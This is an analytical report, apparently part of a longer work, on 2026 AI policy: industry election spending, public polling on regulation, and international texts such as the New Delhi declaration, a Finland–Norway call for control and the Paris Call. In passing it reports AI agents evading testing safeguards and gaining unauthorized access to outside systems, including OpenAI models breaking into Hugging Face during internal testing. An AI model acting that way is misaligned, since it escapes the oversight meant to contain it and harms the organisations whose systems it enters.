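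Money can also have influence without changing who wins. A donor may get meetings with a senator who would have won anyway, and other legislators may avoid AI safety because they don't want to be attacked as Bores was. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of large technology companies, argued that the network's purpose was to intimidate legislators in this way, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If the intimidation worked, the main evidence would be bills that nobody introduced. Bores's defeat may have frightened some legislators, but Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, criticized AI super PACs in his own campaign and won a seat in the state Senate.

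Opponents of a bill also need fewer allies than its supporters. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so a modest group of friendly senators could stop a federal safety law. But that group could not pass the single national framework the network wants, because preemption also needs a new federal law.

### Data centers and the swing to the Democrats

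Republicans did badly across the country in November. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Republicans lost a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, so Graham might have lost South Carolina whatever the industry did. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had supported them, which may partly explain Public First's lower win rate.

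Many voters were thinking about data centers. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that several Democrats made the issue central to their campaigns. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio with such a campaign. Someone who objects to a data center's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about safety plans for frontier models. The ballot measures therefore show that the AI industry was unpopular, but not which rules voters wanted.

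In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their decision. This poll has the same problem, because it combined the two topics and so can't separate people worried about dangerous models from people worried about water and power.

### What Americans say about regulation

Surveys that ask about regulation or the pace of AI get fairly consistent answers:

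| Survey | Date and sample | What it asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Published September 2025, US adults | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% said it should |
| Pew | February 17–23, 2026, US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
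| Annenberg | February 17–March 20, 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Whether government has done too little or too much to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | Whether government is doing enough to regulate AI | 74% said it is not |
| AP-NORC | September 2026, US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026, voters | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds more harm |

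CNN reported the Gallup result in Gold (2025), *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, and Government Technology reported the one from Quinnipiac.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties differed more on the pace of development. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

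Most of these questions don't mention trade-offs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) asks whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly, and a person can answer "too quickly" without accepting a later medical treatment or a smaller lead over China. AP-NORC did ask about competing goals. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

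Gallup's question is the most useful here because it includes a trade-off. Modest changes in wording probably wouldn't reverse an 80 percent majority. But the question combines AI safety with data security, so someone who mainly wants protection from identity theft could agree without caring about catastrophic risk. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a week or ten years. Gallup also didn't specify whether rival countries would slow down, which is the central issue in the race version of the excessive regulation argument.

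A better survey would describe a specific rule and its drawbacks. For example, it could ask whether people would accept a three-month safety review of each new frontier model if Chinese developers had no such review, and vary the length of the review between groups of respondents. The answers would show how much delay people accept and how much China matters to them. They would not show whether the review prevents enough harm to justify the delay, because most people have no more evidence about that than legislators do.

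### Did lobbying cause the retreat from safety rules?

The left-wing news site Truthout argued in *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* that the most politically powerful people are in Silicon Valley, not Washington. It cited the industry's election spending and the unenforceable White House Accord. If Truthout is right, officials repeat the excessive regulation argument because donors want them to.

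Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025, so it could not have influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047 almost a year earlier, Trump's January 2025 order on American AI dominance, or Vance's speech in Paris that February. Investors and executives could have influenced all three men in other ways. Trump's conversations with Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks before he called off the May 2026 order on testing are more direct evidence of influence, but that lobbying seems to have weakened the program without stopping it.

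Officials may also believe what they say. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that state AI laws were "hurting innovation", and many Republicans opposed regulation of other industries long before AI companies had much money to spend. Fortune reported that Sacks already held views close to Leading the Future's when the group launched.

Donors can still influence policy when officials' views are sincere. They can help people who already agree with them gain power or become advisers, and an official who hears mostly from investors can honestly reach the investors' conclusion. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, made a similar complaint about Sacks, calling him a representative of Big Tech whose interests were far from those of Trump's voters.

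Cases of officials changing their positions after money arrived would be more informative, but the public record so far contains few clear ones. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before signing it, as the industry wanted, but that alone doesn't show that Leading the Future caused the changes. Donalds moved away from the network's position after it spent millions on him. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier safety laws after the network launched, so its money has at least not prevented such laws in large states.

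Companies pay to promote both the excessive regulation argument and the case for rules, to which Anthropic has given $40 million, so corporate funding is equal reason to be suspicious of either. Anthropic says stricter rules would bring it more scrutiny and should not apply to smaller developers. Both points are fair, but Anthropic has a financial interest in the outcome. Corporate funding is a reason to check an argument carefully, which still requires evidence about what a rule costs and how much harm it prevents.

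## 2026: the New Delhi summit, the UN call and the Paris Call

Britain's prime minister and other leaders sought an international agreement on AI in 2026. Governments endorsed three texts that year that no court can enforce, one in New Delhi in February, one at the United Nations in September and one in Paris in November. The promises became more specific over the year, and fewer governments made them.

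### What 87 countries agreed in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth global AI summit, after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The summit's declaration has seven pillars, which the hosts called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth.

Under most of these pillars, the governments "take note of" a voluntary project, such as a network of scientific institutions or a charter on spreading access to AI. That phrase appears six times in the copy published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The governments' only commitment is to "advancing our shared aspirations". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in that copy, although the French AI safety think tank CeSIA counted 15 in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*.

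The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". At Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm, and even in the 2025 Paris statement they had promised to address risks to information integrity. In New Delhi they noted only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. They also recognized "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation".

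CeSIA blamed the weak text partly on the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He encouraged other countries to build on American technology instead (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). American objections probably limited what the text could contain. But Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, and a text that all four could accept was unlikely to be demanding in any case.

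India also had its own priorities. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. For a country with no frontier developer, cheaper access to AI may matter more than safety rules it has little power to apply. That is a good reason to hold a summit about access, but it doesn't explain why the governments left out risks that could cross their borders.

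Companies made two promises of their own, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, neither of which concerns catastrophic risk. They agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in neglected languages and cultures. The statistics could help governments see how AI is affecting jobs. The testing was meant to make models more useful outside English-speaking markets, though it might also reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages.

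Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Fortune that any commitments were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

In the days around the summit, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called for more international oversight than the governments offered. CeSIA quotes Sam Altman suggesting a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, Demis Hassabis asking for minimum shared standards, and Dario Amodei describing a global treaty that China would sign. Because the American government was rejecting the idea, the companies risked little by making these calls, which are therefore weak evidence of what the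 three men would accept in practice.

Counts of the declaration's endorsers differ. The embassy's list has 89 names: 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Nolan counted 88 countries and organizations two days after the text came out. One endorser may have joined later, or Nolan may have left out the UN agency.

### The September call for control

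Seven months later, some of the same governments were much more worried, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. On September 21, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement refers to AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems.

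The leaders "call for" action by three groups:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability.

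The leaders used the word "mandatory" in their request to companies. Read literally, they were asking each company to make testing compulsory for itself, which several developers' safety frameworks already do. The leaders may have had legislation in mind, and any of them could have proposed a national law requiring testing, but the text does not commit them to one.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to check what countries do with nuclear material. The AI institution would need a similar power to check whether a developer had crossed a threshold, but the leaders asked only that it "enable" verification. They also set no thresholds and created no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed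 out. Governments would have to negotiate all of that later.

Twenty-two leaders supported the call at its launch. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, and the other 21 came from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were also among the supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative.

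The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so the leaders were mostly asking for changes from companies based elsewhere. The leaders have some power as customers. Von der Leyen's Commission can already fine a developer that sells a model with systemic risk in Europe without testing it, and the call is weaker on this point than the law it enforces.

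President Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN General Assembly. Eight days after the call, he signed the White House Accord with six companies, so by then he accepted that frontier models needed safety controls. He objected to foreign authority over them. That objection fits the race version of the excessive regulation argument if international rules would bind American companies while Chinese companies ignored them. It fits less well if the rules bound both, the case in which a minimum safety level works in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model. An institution that could verify compliance is one way to make the rules bind both.

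### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On November 9, President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, for a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency described it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Companies had already made joint promises at Seoul, so the Paris Call was new only in that governments and developers signed the same text.

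The verbs vary a great deal in strength. These are the main promises in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starting with the firmest:

- Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Developers also commit to disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks.
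- Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks.
- All signatories "agree to publish" the findings of their evaluations that are not sensitive, in a standard format, and to create a public repository.
- On incidents, they "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".
- Developers "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping the safeguards out of open models.

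OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but signed the Paris Call, which contains almost the same shutdown duty. It had also signed the earlier Seoul commitments. The words "internal use" also matter, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. A shutdown mechanism would help in such a case only if someone noticed the break-in quickly.

The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that has never let outsiders test a model could argue that it is keeping this promise. The signatories call rapid alerts essential, but the language on incidents is weaker still and falls far short of the reporting duties in American state laws.

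The signatories also "commit to ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. This adds little where such standards are already law, since companies have to follow them anyway, or where a country has none, since there is nothing to comply with. The promise could become more useful if a government recognized a standard without passing a law, because the companies that signed would already have promised to follow it.

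The promise to publish evaluation results may be the easiest to check, because outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and what is in it. It also goes further than the White House Accord, under which an auditor's findings go to the company's board. But the signatories set no date for publication, and they decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to publish. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

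CeSIA said the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that the call sets no shared risk limits. The missing limits are the more serious problem, because every voluntary text lacks sanctions. The Paris signatories praised the Seoul commitments but did not repeat the promise to stop above a threshold. They promised only to be able to shut a model down, and did not agree on when they would do so.

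Governments could hardly have agreed on a shared limit in a single day. Companies define their thresholds differently, as OpenAI and Meta do for biological weapons, and governments would first need a common way to measure danger. The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating models, which would make a shared limit possible. If they don't build it, the objection will look even stronger.

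### Who signed in Paris

The Paris Call's signatories are harder to count than the New Delhi Declaration's because official copies of the Call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch copy, published the next morning, lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

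Six is the safer number of signatories for the day of signing. The nine states in the Dutch copy are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders had attended, as listed in Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, so Dutch officials may have confused attendance with signature. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), says Andy Burnham took part in the video call but mentions no signature. Three more countries may still have signed overnight, since the Canadian page says the list was open and changing.

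The signatories' list of urgent tasks includes "verification" in the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian copy. The difference has no legal effect, but any later treaty would depend on verification.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. Of the six companies that promised outside audits in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Mistral also signed, though by METR's count it had still not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

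### The Council of Europe's treaty

One international text on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, does create binding rules. The Council, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. Its members had negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part.

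The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, at every stage from design to retirement. Each government that joins must assess and reduce those risks, make sure people can challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. It must apply these duties to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures", so it can regulate private developers lightly.

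The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That would exclude much of the training and internal testing of frontier models. The convention is therefore more relevant to a welfare office that uses an algorithm to refuse benefits than to a model that could help someone build a weapon.

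Nine states and the EU signed the convention on the first day, including Britain, Norway, Israel and the United States under President Biden. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in 2025. Signing shows support, but a state is bound only once it ratifies. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not reached that number by mid-2025 and was not in force. Once it takes effect, governments will report on their progress to a conference of the countries that have joined, but no court will enforce it directly.

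### The summits compared

The table sets the summit texts beside the September call and the convention.

| Text | Signatories | US and China | Strongest duty | Enforcement | What followed in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both | Work together to understand risks and act "as appropriate" | None | No law, but new safety institutes and a regular scientific report |
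| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; separately, 16 companies | US only | Companies stop if they cannot keep a model's risk below their own threshold | None | California, New York and the EU require similar safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | China only | Keep addressing risks to information integrity | None | Nothing traceable |
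| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 states, the EU and a UN agency | Both | None for governments; companies publish usage data and test more languages | None | Nothing traceable |
| Call for control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Neither | None; leaders ask companies to test and UN members to explore an institution | None | Nothing so far |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 states and 10 companies | Neither | Developers can shut models down, even in training | None | Nothing so far |
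| Council of Europe convention, opened 2024 | 9 states and the EU on the first day, more since | US only | Assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to other members once in force | Not in force by mid-2025 |

Only the Seoul commitments, which companies signed and governments did not, clearly influenced later laws. Their promise to publish a safety framework is specific enough to copy into a statute, while a promise to advance shared aspirations is too vague.

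### Do specific texts get fewer signatures?

The New Delhi Declaration, which places no duties on governments, had 89 endorsers, while six states signed the much more specific Paris Call. Most of this gap comes from the number of countries at each meeting. Official delegations from more than 80 countries went to New Delhi, and nearly all of them must have endorsed the text. Ten countries, including France and the United States, took part in Macron's meeting in Paris, and six signed. The Paris Call's specific wording may have put off the other four.

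The overlap between the lists also suggests that many governments will sign a stronger text if offered one. Of the 20 countries behind the September call, 16 had endorsed the New Delhi text. Five of the six states that signed the Paris Call had joined the September call, and the sixth was France, the host. Another 71 New Delhi endorsers had not joined the September call when it launched, but it isn't clear how many of them Stubb and Støre had asked.

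Mentioning danger doesn't seem to stop countries from signing either. All 28 countries at Bletchley accepted a text about catastrophic harm. The Paris statement of 2025 left that subject out, and the United States and Britain refused to sign. The change of American government between the two summits probably mattered more than the wording.

Whether the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, both signed is a better test than the number of signatories. The only summit texts both have signed are those from Bletchley and New Delhi, where neither government accepted a duty to regulate frontier developers. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the worry that a text both countries will sign is unlikely to constrain either of them, and a text that leaves them out can't bind most frontier developers except when they sell abroad.

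### Geneva and Manchester in 2027

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in 2027. According to CeSIA, the Swiss government has promoted Geneva as the center of multilateral diplomacy and wants to return to questions of governance, which the hosts in Paris and New Delhi pushed aside.

Britain will also lead the G20, a group of the largest economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants its leaders to agree on his "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027 (dates from IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Besides quick incident reports and independent checks on developers, 10 Downing Street lists two broader guardrails for the compact. The first is that people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in. The second is that AI should serve purposes such as science and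 medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Few governments would object to these as principles. The difficulty will come with the details, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Such standards would have to rely on current safety techniques. In a letter to Burnham, the institute wrote that these techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

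According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Politico's sources in and around the British government expected little progress in Miami, where Trump hands over the G20 presidency. They thought Burnham would start private talks instead. He hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Unlike Brown, who was negotiating after banks had failed, Burnham has to persuade governments to act before most of the harm he fears has happened.

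One senior figure told Politico that Britain might need something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could go further than the whole G20 and make its standards a condition of selling models in its members' markets. Without that condition, a coalition that excluded the United States and China would have the same weakness as the September call. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the Manchester summit. Frontier developers will probably have released several more generations of models by then.
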